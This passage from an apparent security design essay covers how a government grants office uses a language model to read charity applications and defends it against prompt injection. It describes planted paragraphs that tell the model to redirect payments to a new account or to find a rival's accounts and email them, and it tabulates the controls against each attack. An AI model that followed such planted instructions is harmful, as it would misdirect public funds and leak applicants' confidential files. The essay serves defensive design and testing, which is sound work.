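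The record search is now an ordinary function that takes the current applicant's number and returns that applicant's earlier accounts. If there are none, the code sends a standard letter. Bank details go directly to the finance system, and the reader's output has no field for them. CaMeL would add little because the steps never change. The office might want it later if officials start asking open-ended questions across many files.

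Suppose the programme adds a rule that a charity's annual income can't exceed $2 million. A charity enters $2.6 million on the form, but its budget gives an "adjusted income for eligibility" of $1.9 million. The model that reads the documents takes the lower figure. The code compares the form's figure with the limit, marks the condition as failed and shows the official both numbers. If the charity also enters $1.9 million on the form, this check won't catch it. That is ordinary fraud, which grants offices faced before they had language models. Comparing the form with earlier audited accounts might reveal it, but a new charity may not have any.

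Suppose a consultant who prepares applications for thirty charities adds a paragraph to each, stating that payments should go to a new account. The reader may repeat this in its description of the project, but the finance system doesn't take account details from that description. Staff who want to change an account have to phone the charity on a number already on file. CaMeL and Randori both failed on a task where software pays according to an attachment, and this design removes that task. The phone check is weaker for new applicants, because the consultant may have supplied the only number on file. For them, staff should get the number from a source the consultant doesn't control.

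A paragraph on page 31 contains an instruction for the model to find a rival's accounts and email them to the applicant. The reader has no search or email tool, and the rival's accounts never enter its context. Even if it follows the instruction completely, it can only write a strange description of the project. No single part of the system now meets all three conditions for data theft.

| Attack | Control that stops it | What remains |
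|---|---|---|
| False income figure | Code that takes income from the form and flags conflicts | A lie on the form itself, and claims that exist only in prose |
| Changed bank account | Separate finance record and a call to a known number | New applicants, and staff who skip the call |
| Emailing case files | Reader without tools, search limited to one applicant, standard letters | An official who pastes internal text into a letter |

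The grants team can test all of this without writing any injections. It replaces the reader with a short program that returns the worst output the format allows, such as a false figure in every field and a description full of links, and then checks how the rest of the system responds. If the system transfers money or sends out a file, the design has a flaw, whatever success rate the model's developer has published. The team should repeat the test whenever someone adds a feature.
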